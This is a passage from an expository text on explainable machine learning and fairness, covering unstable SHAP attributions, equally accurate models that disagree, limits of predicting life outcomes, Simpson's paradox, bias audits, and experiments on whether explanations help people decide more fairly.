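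SHAP was less consistent for the same user. In five runs, Paul McCartney was the only page that appeared in the top three every time, and SHAP needed eight times as many samples to produce the same top three in every run. The deletion search gave the same answer each time, but only because it had a fixed rule for choosing among many valid answers. A rule favouring popular pages gave some users completely different explanations. A company could likewise choose a rule that shows people the least embarrassing reasons.

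The variety is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a shared bias. Suppose 1,000 pages are popular mainly with group B, each raises a person's risk score slightly, and each member of B has liked 20 of them. Two members have only 0.4 of these pages in common on average. If each refused member's explanation names three of the pages they liked, chosen at random, each page appears in only 0.3% of the explanations. A thousand refused members could compare their explanations without noticing that they were all refused for the same reason.

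Adding up explanations page by page, as Moeyersoms and colleagues did, would not be enough here because no single page would stand out. PreCoF, which compares how often each feature appears in the two groups' explanations, would have the same difficulty. The auditor would have to know that the 1,000 pages belong together and add up their contributions.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

When data is scarce, several models can also fit it about equally well. Suppose almost every night student in the school's records also has a job, and almost every day student does not. A model that adds 0.40 for night study then fits about as well as one that adds 0.40 for having a job. Both predict 0.60 for an applicant who has a job and studies at night, but one attributes the extra 0.40 to night study and the other to the job. For an applicant who has a job and studies by day, the first model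 predicts 0.20 and the second 0.60. Only records of past students with one feature but not the other could show which model is right, and the school has hardly any.

Rudin expected that when many models are equally good, at least one of them will be readable. But each readable model explains only its own predictions. Singh and Castillo looked for alternatives to RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. They collected 78 simple scoring formulas whose training error was within one percentage point of the best they had found, with similar gaps between groups. Any two of the formulas gave a randomly chosen person the same prediction 91% of the time, but for about 30% of people at least one formula disagreed with the rest. The weights varied substantially even where the predictions matched, so a prisoner's explanation could depend on which formula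 the prison adopted.

The disagreements were mostly about people close to the threshold. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same thing, and that the variation disproportionately affected minority groups. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with statistically indistinguishable overall performance made conflicting predictions for the same patient. More flexible models disagreed less in that study because they were more accurate.

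Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the formulas produces. Compared with single formulas fitted for accuracy, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk from 43% to 28% in their test, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend this as giving the prisoner the benefit of the doubt. A better explanation method would not remove the need to choose who should bear the consequences of uncertainty.

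*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP feature rankings between pairs of models that made the same predictions. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, the rankings differed substantially in 35% of pairs. They were usually similar for models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. One example is a defendant whom both models classify as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. The 35% figure depends on the study's threshold for a substantial difference, a rank correlation below 0.5. The models also had to match only on the yes-or-no prediction, so some of the differences in attribution may reflect differences in the underlying scores.

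Even with a single model, the reasons can change because SHAP usually fills in hidden features from a sample of people. At the school, the independent version of SHAP gives a night student +0.20 for night study when half the comparison students study at night. In random samples of 100 students, that share would usually be between 40% and 60%, so the attribution would usually be between +0.16 and +0.24. This variation hardly matters when only one feature is important, but it can reorder features with similar attributions.

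*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this with samples of 100. For one person whom a model confidently refused credit, two runs gave top-three lists with no feature in common. The paper also separated the effect of rerunning SHAP from that of retraining the model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, which had 392 and 988 records, and rerunning SHAP caused more on those with about 45,000. A larger comparison sample can make SHAP's output for one model more stable, but it can't show which of several equally accurate models to explain.

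### How much of behaviour is predictable?

More records would help with many of these problems, but they may still be of little use in predicting what a person will do next. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers had followed families in large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years up to age 9, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, the household's eviction and material hardship, and the main carer's lay-off and job training. They showed the teams the outcomes for half of the families and scored the final predictions by $R^2$ on families whose outcomes they had kept back. The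 best scores were only about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best score for grades, 0.19, means the typical error was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every child.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that scores for yes-or-no outcomes are harder to compare because the base rates differ. Among the training families, 21% experienced a lay-off and 6% an eviction. The best lay-off predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.03, so if they were well calibrated, they typically differed from the base rate by only about 7 percentage points. Explaining one of these predictions would mean explaining why a family got, say, 28% instead of 21%.

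The four-variable regression that did nearly as well used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. It therefore used a protected attribute directly. For every outcome, even the teams' two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the real results. Agreement among models, and among their explanations, is therefore weak evidence that the models are right about a family.

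Lundberg and colleagues separate two reasons for such errors:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+E\big[(\hat f(X)-E(Y\mid X))^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is how much outcomes vary among people with identical records $X$. No algorithm can reduce it without new features or a different task. The second term is how far the model's prediction $\hat f(X)$ is from the true average for those people, which better methods or more cases can reduce.

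To find out why the predictions were wrong, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. Lola's predicted grade average was 3.04, but her actual average was 3.75. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in difficulty, which the survey had not recorded. Bella's father died after the last survey before the prediction, and her grades fell. The researchers didn't find a short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions for everyone.

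The follow-up, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, shows that the six outcomes were not unusually difficult to predict. It covers 484 outcomes in the same survey, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A regression with just one feature came within 0.01 of the chosen model's $R^2$ at the median. The most predictable outcomes included whether the child's parents were married to each other ($R^2$ of 0.63) and the child's height (0.62). A model with only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 also reached 0.62 for height.

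Those models did not include the newest methods, and the survey covered only a few thousand families. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with far more data. In a Dutch competition, 147 researchers predicted who would have a child within three years. Some had registers of the whole population, with about 4 million people for training, and others had surveys with known outcomes for fewer than 1,000 people. Predictions were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of people who had a child that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

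The best register model had an F1 score of 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. The survey model was tested on only 395 people, so its interval ran from 0.68 to 0.83, while the register model's ran from 0.589 to 0.593. Births were more common in the survey data, which raises F1, but the register model still did no better than the survey model after the researchers adjusted for this. The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have children, and predictions based on that answer alone scored 0.64. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) each scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below an ensemble of decision trees.

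Some of the remaining error is due to chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure, and estimated that these alone would cap the score of even a fully informed model at 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the data and assumptions. The best models scored well below that, so better data could still help.

Other researchers are more hopeful about language models. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that predictions from essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958 came close to or beat those from genetic data or expert assessment, though the researchers caution that the results may not apply to today's pupils. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tuned a model with 24 billion parameters on life histories written as text. They suggest that conventional methods may do badly because they discard the order of events.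 The Dutch result counts against that as a general explanation, because models designed to use the order of events did not win there. An essay, like a stated intention to have children, may contain information that an administrative record lacks.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a weak prediction describes the model but reveals very little about the person. It can help a developer find a proxy, because an inaccurate model can still treat groups differently, but it should not be read as an account of someone's life. The best model in the Fragile Families Challenge predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy whom Lundberg and colleagues call Charles. An attribution could have divided the 3.15 among thousands of facts from his first nine years. His actual average was 1.75, in a term when he attended an online school from the basement and often played video games there.

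## What if people behave differently from one another?

When there is little data on each person, predicting what someone will do means using data from other people, which works only if those people are similar in relevant ways. When a population mixes groups that behave differently, a model can get the overall rates right and still give the wrong reason for most people's behaviour.

Suppose a second school has records of 1,000 past students, half of whom had jobs. The table shows how many dropped out:

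| | Studied by day | Studied at night |
|---|---|---|
| Working students | 50 of 100 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Full-time students | 40 of 400 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| All students | 90 of 500 (18%) | 165 of 500 (33%) |

Night students dropped out less often than day students among those with jobs, and also among those without. In the school as a whole, they dropped out nearly twice as often. This is Simpson's paradox, and it happens here because most night students had jobs, and students with jobs dropped out far more often whatever their hours. The 15-point gap in the bottom row is the sum of two effects that pull in opposite directions:

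$$33-18=\underbrace{0.8\times(-10)+0.2\times(-5)}_{-9}+\underbrace{(0.8-0.2)\times 50+(0.2-0.8)\times 10}_{+24}$$

The −9 is the difference between students of the same kind who keep different hours. The +24 comes from the mix of students, since 80% of night students had jobs and only 20% of day students did.

A model that receives only study hours would predict a risk of 33% for night students and 18% for day students. Even a highly faithful explanation would show every night student that their hours had raised the prediction, because the model works that way. The predictions are also badly wrong within each group. If the school refused anyone with a predicted risk above 25%, it would turn away full-time night students, whose true risk is 5%, and admit working day students, whose true risk is 50%.

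Adding jobs to the model would solve this, if the school had recorded them. Fennell and colleagues designed S3D's blocks partly to handle such mixtures. On these records, S3D would select jobs first and then drop night study, unless its penalty for an extra bin was very small. Without night study, the explanation would not mention hours, so it would avoid the wrong reason.

However, the split figures are not always the right ones to act on. If students study at night because they have jobs, splitting by job removes a distortion. But if night classes free up the day and lead students to take jobs, having a job is an effect of night study, and splitting by job hides that effect. The table would look the same in both cases.

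### Searching for reversals

The usual real example is a lawsuit over graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, but department by department women did about as well as men, and in some slightly better. Women had applied more to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, retell the case and complain that researchers don't routinely check for such reversals, so they wrote a program that does. It takes two features at a time and works as follows:

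1. Fit a trend between one feature and the outcome across everyone.
2. Divide people into bins by the other feature and fit the same trend in each bin.
3. Flag the pair if the overall trend and the average direction of the trends in the bins differ.

On Stack Exchange, 11 features gave 110 ordered pairs, and the program flagged seven. One of these involved how long people keep answering questions without a break. Among sessions of the same length, askers were less likely to accept each answer than the one before. Across all sessions combined, they were more likely to accept later answers, which alone would suggest that people warm up. However, people who write only one answer per session have lower acceptance rates, and they lower the average only for first answers.

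Another pair affects S3D's explanations. S3D's leading feature on Stack Exchange is a user's number of earlier answers, and users with more earlier answers generally have a higher chance of having a new one accepted. But among users with the same reputation score, those who had written more answers did worse, except at very high reputations. Users earn reputation partly by having answers accepted, so someone who reached a given score with fewer answers was probably better at answering to begin with. Splitting by reputation therefore compares talented newcomers with less talented veterans, and doesn't show that writing another answer makes anyone worse.

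The same three researchers extended the search to two learning sites in *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data* (2018). This version chose bins to make the outcomes within each as similar as possible, and also looked for splits that mattered without reversing a trend. It flagged 8 of 110 pairs on Stack Exchange, 32 of 342 on Khan Academy and 51 of 462 on Duolingo. On Khan Academy, for instance, students seemed to do slightly better at night, but the strongest students did better in the morning.

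Some of these findings are less surprising than they look. The strongest one listed for Duolingo relates perfect lessons to the number of lessons a user took, after splitting users by how many perfect lessons they had in total. Among users with 10 perfect lessons, half the lessons were perfect for those who took 20, and a quarter for those who took 40. More lessons must go with worse performance in such a group because everyone in it has the same number of perfect lessons. In another Duolingo example, users who did worst in their first five lessons improved with practice, while those who did best got worse. Alipourfard and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean, because some of the best starters were just lucky at first.

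None of the features was a protected attribute, so neither paper measured bias. But both show that pooled trends in this kind of data often need checking, and that splitting the data can create a misleading pattern as well as remove one.

### From many people to one person

A pattern across people can also be the reverse of the pattern within each person. For example, one student on an online course might log in twice in a normal week and score 60, but log in four times in a hard week and score 55. Another might log in eight times in a normal week and score 80, but ten times in a hard week and score 75. The student who logs in more scores higher, but each student scores lower in the weeks when they log in more. If a model were trained on averages from many such students, an explanation of a low prediction would attribute it to too few logins. That would be true of the model, but neither student's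 own record suggests that logging in more would help.

Psychologists call a process *ergodic* if patterns across people match patterns within one person over time. This is a demanding assumption because it requires people to be alike and not to change in relevant ways. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus tested it in 2018 with data from six samples. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, they found up to four times as much variance within individuals as across the group. Fear and avoidance were always positively correlated across people, but the correlation varied much more within individuals. One subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

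These studies measured feelings and habits rather than school or bank records, so we can't use their results to estimate how often an explanation of a dropout score would mislead. Some patterns may still carry over from groups to individuals even when ergodicity fails in general. Each pattern therefore has to be checked, which takes many observations of the same person. With seven lessons, the median in the Duolingo data, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.4 and 0.9.

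Released prisoners return to prison at a falling rate as the years pass, but Alipourfard and colleagues repeat a warning by Vaupel and Yashin that this decline can appear even if nobody calms down with age. Suppose 50 of 100 released prisoners will never reoffend and each of the other 50 has a 40% chance of returning each year. In the first year 20% of the 100 return, in the second 15% of the remaining 80, and in the third about 11% of the remaining 68. The rate falls because those likely to reoffend are gradually leaving the group. A risk tool would be right to lower the score of someone who has been out for three years, but only because that person more probably belongs to the half who never reoffend, not because three years of freedom changed them.

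### Explanations that fit some groups worse

After-the-fact explanations simplify a model, and the simplification can be more accurate for one group than another. If a model's predictions follow a straight line for most men and a curve for most women, a linear explanation will be accurate for most men and wrong for many women.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how large such differences were. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets and explained both with several methods. They then counted how often the explanation, used as a model itself, gave the same yes-or-no answer as the original model. The table shows how much this agreement, called fidelity, differed between groups in percentage points, using the average difference between pairs when there were more than two groups.

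| Prediction | Groups | LIME on logistic regression | LIME on neural network | Decision tree on neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Two sexes | 2.4 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

For the bar exam network, LIME's fidelity was 21.4 points below the average in the racial group where it was lowest. The paper's introduction mentions gaps of up to 7% between groups, which understates its results. The gaps were small for logistic regression, as expected, because LIME fits a linear formula and logistic regression is nearly linear. Large gaps appeared in two of the four datasets.

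SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, but only because its attributions reproduce every prediction by construction. Gaps appeared when the researchers restricted SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep an explanation short. LIME's gaps also grew as its explanations got shorter. A bank that sends every customer the top three reasons may therefore be giving some groups worse explanations than others.

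Unequal fidelity can also mislead an auditor who judges a model by its explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{gap}(E)-\text{gap}(B)=\bar\varepsilon_1-\bar\varepsilon_0$$

Here $\text{gap}(B)$ is the difference between two groups' average predictions from the original model, and $\text{gap}(E)$ is the same difference according to the explanation. $\bar\varepsilon_1$ and $\bar\varepsilon_0$ are the explanation's average errors in the two groups. Suppose the model approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and the explanation is right on average about group A but overstates approvals in group B by 15 points. The auditor would see a gap of 5 points when the real one is 20.

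Errors in opposite directions cancel in this formula. For the income network, LIME's average error differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes, despite a 20.6-point gap in how often it agreed with the model. An auditor who compared only group averages would have got a fairly accurate estimate of the gap in average scores from the explanations, but would have missed that they misdescribed many more individuals of one sex than of the other.

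Attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. Training LIME's formulas a second time, with extra weight on the cases they had got wrong, narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending dataset. Fitting the decision trees to data with equal numbers from each group mostly didn't help. Making the bar exam network fairer cut the tree's gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the tree still ranked people less faithfully in some groups than in others. For intensive care, the researchers also kept only ten features that revealed almost nothing about a patient's sex. The gaps in agreement fell to 0.6 points or less, although gaps in ranking again remained for the trees.

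Popoola and Sheppard write in their 2026 survey that explanation quality is systematically lower for minorities. Balagopalan and colleagues' results don't fully support this, since the worst-served group was not always the smallest. The survey also describes newer methods, including several by Popoola and Sheppard. One of them, FairX, penalises a model during training if its explanations change with a person's group. Another, MESD, compares explanations across groups defined by more than one attribute, such as older women, and gives extra weight to those with the worst results. Both are meant to make a model's reasons more alike across groups, which is a different goal from equal fidelity. A model could treat everyone's records by the same rules and still be harder to summarise for one group, because that group's records fall where the model's behaviour is more complicated.

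### What it costs to split the population

If pooling hides differences, the obvious remedy is to fit and check the model separately for each subgroup. These subgroups must include combinations of attributes, because checking one attribute at a time can miss unequal treatment. Suppose women and men in groups A and B are four equally common combinations, and a model refuses every woman in A, every man in B and nobody else. It then refuses half of the women, half of the men, half of A and half of B, so the disparity appears only when the combinations are checked. Researchers call this *fairness gerrymandering*.

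Each added characteristic multiplies the number of subgroups. Splitting 1,000 students by group, sex, job and five age bands produces 40 subgroups with an average of 25 people each. Estimates from so few people are very uncertain, and pulling them towards the overall rate brings back the problem that the split was meant to solve. Alipourfard and colleagues required at least 100 data points in every bin and allowed no more than 20 bins per feature, but some of their results were still noisy where there was little data.

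Testing more subgroups also makes an auditor more likely to mistake luck for bias. If a model treats all 40 subgroups fairly and an auditor tests each one at the 5% level, two of them will look biased on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% (assuming the tests are independent). The auditor can demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5% threshold by 40. But keeping the same chance of detecting real bias then requires about twice as many people in each subgroup, and splitting the data into more subgroups leaves far fewer people in each.

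The search for reversals has the same weakness. In their first paper, Alipourfard and colleagues tested each trend at the 5% level, described no correction for the number of tests, and weighted every bin equally, however few people were in it. They had millions of answers, so chance is unlikely to explain the main trends on Stack Exchange. A school with 1,000 students couldn't be so confident. It could use half of its records to find suspicious subgroups and test only those on the other half, which avoids most of the false alarms but halves the data again.

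### Finding where a model discriminates

Some recent methods search for the affected subgroups automatically instead of testing a list. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) extends the test of changing only a person's protected attributes. The method tries many combinations of race, sex and age on the same record, sorts the resulting scores into bands five points wide, and counts how many bands contain a score. A count of 1 means the attributes made little difference, while a count of 20 means they could move the person's score to any part of the scale.

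Their tool, HyFair, uses a mathematical solver to find a record whose score depends on protected attributes, then searches at random for records with higher counts. It then fits a decision tree that describes where the highest counts occur. The researchers tried it on 20 neural networks trained on census income or bank marketing data. In one income network, it found about 2,245 records where protected attributes changed the score. About four of these reached 19 bands, which means the attributes made their scores almost arbitrary.

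For that network, the tree singled out people who worked roughly 39 to 64 hours a week, had no civilian spouse and had limited capital gains, among other conditions. Their native country also had to be the United States, Cambodia, England, Puerto Rico, Canada or Germany. These are the first six countries in the dataset's list, so the tree probably just split the countries by their numerical codes. A developer could use the rule to find affected records, but some parts of it may have no meaning.

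The developer could also use the rule as a guardrail that stops the network from scoring people in the affected region. This reduced the highest count in all 18 networks where the researchers tried it, though often by only about one band. The number of affected records fell from about 1,660 to 7 in one network but rose from about 1,930 to 2,320 in another. Somebody still has to decide about the people who aren't scored. Retraining on the discriminatory examples lowered accuracy by at most 2% and often left fewer affected records, but Akash and colleagues found that it often raised the highest count.

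A model may still be unfair even if HyFair finds no violations. The researchers treated two of the bank networks as certified fair, although an older tool called Fairify had found violations in both. HyFair may also flag combinations of features that no real person has. Like the simple test, it can't detect proxies.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, compare real people instead. Their auditor picks one person from each group and learns only the difference between the model's decisions about them. For two groups this is 1, 0 or −1, and its average over many random pairs is the gap in demographic parity. The auditor then looks at how the average varies with a feature:

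$$e_q(z_1,z_2)=E\big[h(X_1)-h(X_2)\mid X_1^{(q)}=z_1,\;X_2^{(q)}=z_2\big]$$

$h$ is the decision, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are people from the two groups, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their values of feature $q$. At the school that refuses night students, $h$ is 1 for a refusal, and each pair drawn has one applicant from B and one from A. In 64% of pairs the applicant from B studies at night and the one from A by day, which gives a difference of 1. In 4% it is the other way round, which gives −1. Pairs with the same hours always have a difference of zero. The average is 0.60, which is the school's 60-point gap, so the probe shows that the gap comes entirely from night study, which HyFair would have missed.

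In tests on records of reoffending, German credit and school grades, the method usually estimated the overall gap more accurately than two simpler audits after 1,000 queries. In the reoffending data, called COMPAS, the differences were larger for non-white people with several earlier arrests. In the school data, differences between the sexes were larger among students who had failed classes or went out a lot. Ajarra and Basu tested what happens if a company gives false answers to hide its bias. When up to 40% of the answers were open to manipulation, a more robust version's error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 on one COMPAS model.

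The method's ranking of features needs more caution. The method ranks features by the size of these differences, and it includes pairs of people with different values of the feature. If the school still refused all night students but half of each group studied at night, there would be no gap between the groups. Every pair with different hours would still show the largest possible difference, so night study would top the list. Ajarra and Basu warn against reading the probes as causal effects or as ordinary measures of a feature's importance. An auditor can guard against this mistake by checking whether the feature's values differ between the groups, and whether people with the same value still get different decisions.

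## Do people who see explanations decide more fairly?

People who act on a model's predictions usually see one case at a time and have a few minutes to decide, while an auditor can run the model thousands of times. An explanation might help them notice that a prediction is unfair, override it, and make fairer decisions overall, but experiments have produced the first two effects without the third.

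The school that refuses night students shows that overriding a model does not always make decisions fairer. Its model refuses 80 of 100 applicants from group B and 20 of 100 from group A. Suppose an admissions officer distrusts the model and admits half of the refused applicants at random. Refusals fall to 40 and 10, and the gap between the groups falls from 60 points to 30, even though the officer has not tried to identify the students who would have finished. If the officer instead overrides only the refusals that seem surprising, and those happen to be the 20 from A, the gap grows to 80 points.

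### Noticing unfairness

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, measured only the first outcome. They showed 160 online workers predictions of reoffending from a logistic regression that was fitted to the COMPAS data and used race as a feature. Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two described the model in general, showing either how much each feature counted or how often past defendants with each feature had reoffended. The other two were about the defendant, showing either which single changes to the record would have reversed the prediction or how many past defendants with the same record had reoffended.

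Every worker judged six defendants, two of whom would have received a different prediction if their race alone had been different. Workers rated the predictions for those two as less fair, and the difference was larger with individual explanations than with general ones. Workers also rated a second version of the model, in which the researchers had removed almost all of the influence of race, as fairer.

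The workers' reactions depended on what they already believed. Telling them that a defendant would have got a better prediction if white lowered the ratings given by those who thought it unfair to use race, but not by the third who thought it fair or were neutral. This pattern became statistically significant only after the researchers added the workers' prior views to the analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, an explanation can reveal that a model uses race, but whether readers object depends on their existing views about using race.

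### Noticing the bias and following it anyway

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) studied decisions as well as perceptions in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They used real loans from the lending site Prosper and assigned each borrower an invented gender, so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. Some participants saw the borrower's university instead, which was a proxy for gender because several of the universities were women's colleges. A logistic regression trained on these records gave lower scores to women in the gender version and to graduates of women's colleges in the university version.

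The 350 participants, all laypeople, each saw ten loan applicants and the model's prediction for each. The model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time but only two of the five women, a ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants then made their own prediction for each applicant, which the researchers treated as accepting or rejecting the applicant. Afterwards the researchers told everyone something about the model's bias and gave them ten more applicants.

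The table shows how each step changed participants' ratings of the model's fairness (on a five-point scale), the shares of women and men they accepted, and *parity*, the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's. Asterisks mark changes that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What the researchers added | Feature shown | Fairness rating | Women accepted | Men accepted | Parity |
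|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Gender | −0.89* | −13 points* | −4 points | −0.13* |
| Explanations | University | +0.11 | −7 points* | 0 | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosure, with explanations | Gender | −0.01 | +8 points* | +2 points | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosure, with explanations | University | −0.43* | +7 points* | 0 | +0.10* |
| Bias and proxy disclosure, with explanations | University | −0.66* | +10 points* | −3 points | +0.16* |
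| Bias and proxy disclosure, no explanations | University | −0.42* | +8 points | +1 point | +0.06 |

The first row shows the most surprising result. People who saw a bar for gender rated the model as much less fair than people who saw no explanation, but they accepted fewer women. Many wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, and those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to predict repayment or stay neutral. Across all participants, however, the explanations increased agreement with the model's bias.

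In the second row, people did not notice the bias. Their comments suggest they treated a bar showing that the college counted against the applicant as evidence about the college. Without explanations, participants judged colleges by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, they adopted the model's assessment and gave a reason for it. One wrote of a graduate of a women's college that "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

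Participants were still fairer than the model in every condition. They corrected some of its bias, and the explanations reduced how much they corrected.

Explanations also raised accuracy, by 4 points when participants saw gender and 2 points when they saw the university. But the participants didn't necessarily judge people better, because the researchers scored accuracy against estimated outcomes that included the invented gap in repayment. Anyone who followed the model's bias would therefore look more accurate. The gap was meant to represent unfair historical data. A reader who thinks such gaps are real could describe the same behaviour as learning from the model, which is one reason demographic parity is a disputed measure.

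The researchers counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model, which may also have hidden some resistance. Once participants knew about the bias, some who recognised it in a particular case chose "neutral". A real loan officer has to accept or refuse, and might have done either.

### Telling people about the bias

The *bias disclosure* showed participants the model's rates for the men and women they had just judged. It also showed that the ratio between these rates was below 0.80, the threshold American regulators use. The *proxy disclosure* added a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women. Participants who didn't get the chart learned only that models can discriminate through unexpected features, such as postcodes that are associated with race.

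Among people who had explanations and saw universities, both versions of the disclosure raised parity, and the fuller version raised it more. But this only brought parity back to about its level among people who had neither explanations nor disclosures, with a difference of no more than 0.03 in either direction. People who had both did recognise the bias more often than people who had neither. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend explanations and disclosures for helping people notice bias, but did not find the combination effective for making decisions fairer. They suggest that anyone who uses explanations anyway should also disclose the bias.

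They also conclude that disclosures worked better with explanations than without, but the evidence for this is weaker than the reported significance levels make it appear. Full disclosure raised the acceptance of women by 8 points without explanations and 10 points with them, and the group without explanations was smaller (48 people against 69), which makes significance harder to reach. The effects on parity were 0.06 without explanations and 0.16 with them, a difference of 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.06, which could be due to chance. Everyone also received some disclosure before the second set of applicants, so no group shows how much people would have changed through practice alone.

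Some participants couldn't use what they had learned. One suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to find discrimination in the charts, and others forgot which colleges were mixed. Another wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People who trusted AI more in general were less likely to notice the bias through universities, but the disclosures weakened the link between trust and unfair decisions.

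Disclosure also requires that someone has already measured the bias and found the proxy. By then, the developer could usually fix the model instead of asking every loan officer to correct for its bias. Goyal and colleagues reply that this isn't always possible, for example when a lender rents a model from another company and can't change it.

### More overrides, but no better aimed

*Over-reliance* means following a recommendation that is wrong. Explanations are supposed to reduce it by exposing bad reasons, but they can increase it by making any recommendation look well thought out. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) cites an experiment in which explanations that conveyed nothing about the model produced about as much trust as real ones, and a review in which explanations did not significantly improve accuracy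 in most studies. There are exceptions, such as a study in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception.

In their own experiment, Schoeffer and colleagues varied the explanations while keeping the AI's recommendations the same. They asked 600 laypeople to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every right answer. One group saw only the AI's recommendation. A second also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research". A third saw highlighted words related to gender, such as pronouns, "husband" or "dance". The highlights came from applying LIME to two real models that gave the same recommendations for all 14 people. Schoeffer and colleagues cite the LimeOut papers among those claiming that LIME helps people assess fairness, and say they set out to challenge this claim.

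The AI was right about eight of the 14 people. All six of its mistakes followed the stereotype. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, that people who saw gendered words thought the AI less fair and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words. But they overrode both correct and wrong recommendations more often. Among people who saw explanations, those who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it fairest overrode 31%. Among people who saw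 gendered words, the proportion of overrides that corrected a mistake was about the same however fair they thought the AI was.

The gendered words nevertheless made one measure of fairness much better. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men professors. The gendered words cut this gap from about 19 points to under 10, partly by leading participants to mistake more of the men for teachers.

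Indiscriminate overriding would have a similar effect. Four of the biographies belonged to women professors, three of whom the AI got wrong, and three belonged to men professors, all of whom it got right. Someone who overrode every recommendation with the same probability $r$ would mistake women professors for teachers more often than men professors by

$$\frac{3(1-r)+r}{4}-r=0.75-1.5\,r$$

The gap is 75 points for someone who always follows the AI and zero for someone who overrides half of its recommendations at random. Every extra 10 points of random overriding removes 15 points of the gap, so a fall of 10 points isn't evidence that anyone had learned to recognise the AI's mistakes. The real participants didn't override entirely at random. Those who saw gendered words were especially ready to override the AI when it called a woman a teacher, but they did this whether or not she was one.

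De-Arteaga says in the university's summary that explanations don't "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The claim about fairness is too strong if equal error rates count as fairness, because the gap in error rates did shrink. An employer may also prefer mistakes that fall evenly on men and women to mistakes that fall mainly on women, even if the total stays the same.

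The job-related words had the opposite effect. When people saw them, they corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men, overrode more of its correct recommendations about women, and had larger gender gaps in both kinds of error. A company that wanted fewer complaints could therefore choose explanations without gendered words and leave the recommendations unchanged. People using the system could then make less fair decisions while believing the system was fairer.

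### Rental bids

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin had participants act as travel agents who bid for one-night stays in New York on behalf of clients. Participants saw 21 facts about each listing, including the host's race, and earned more the lower they bid, as long as the bid reached the host's secret asking price. Most participants had an AI's estimate of that price for the first ten listings, then bid on ten more without help.

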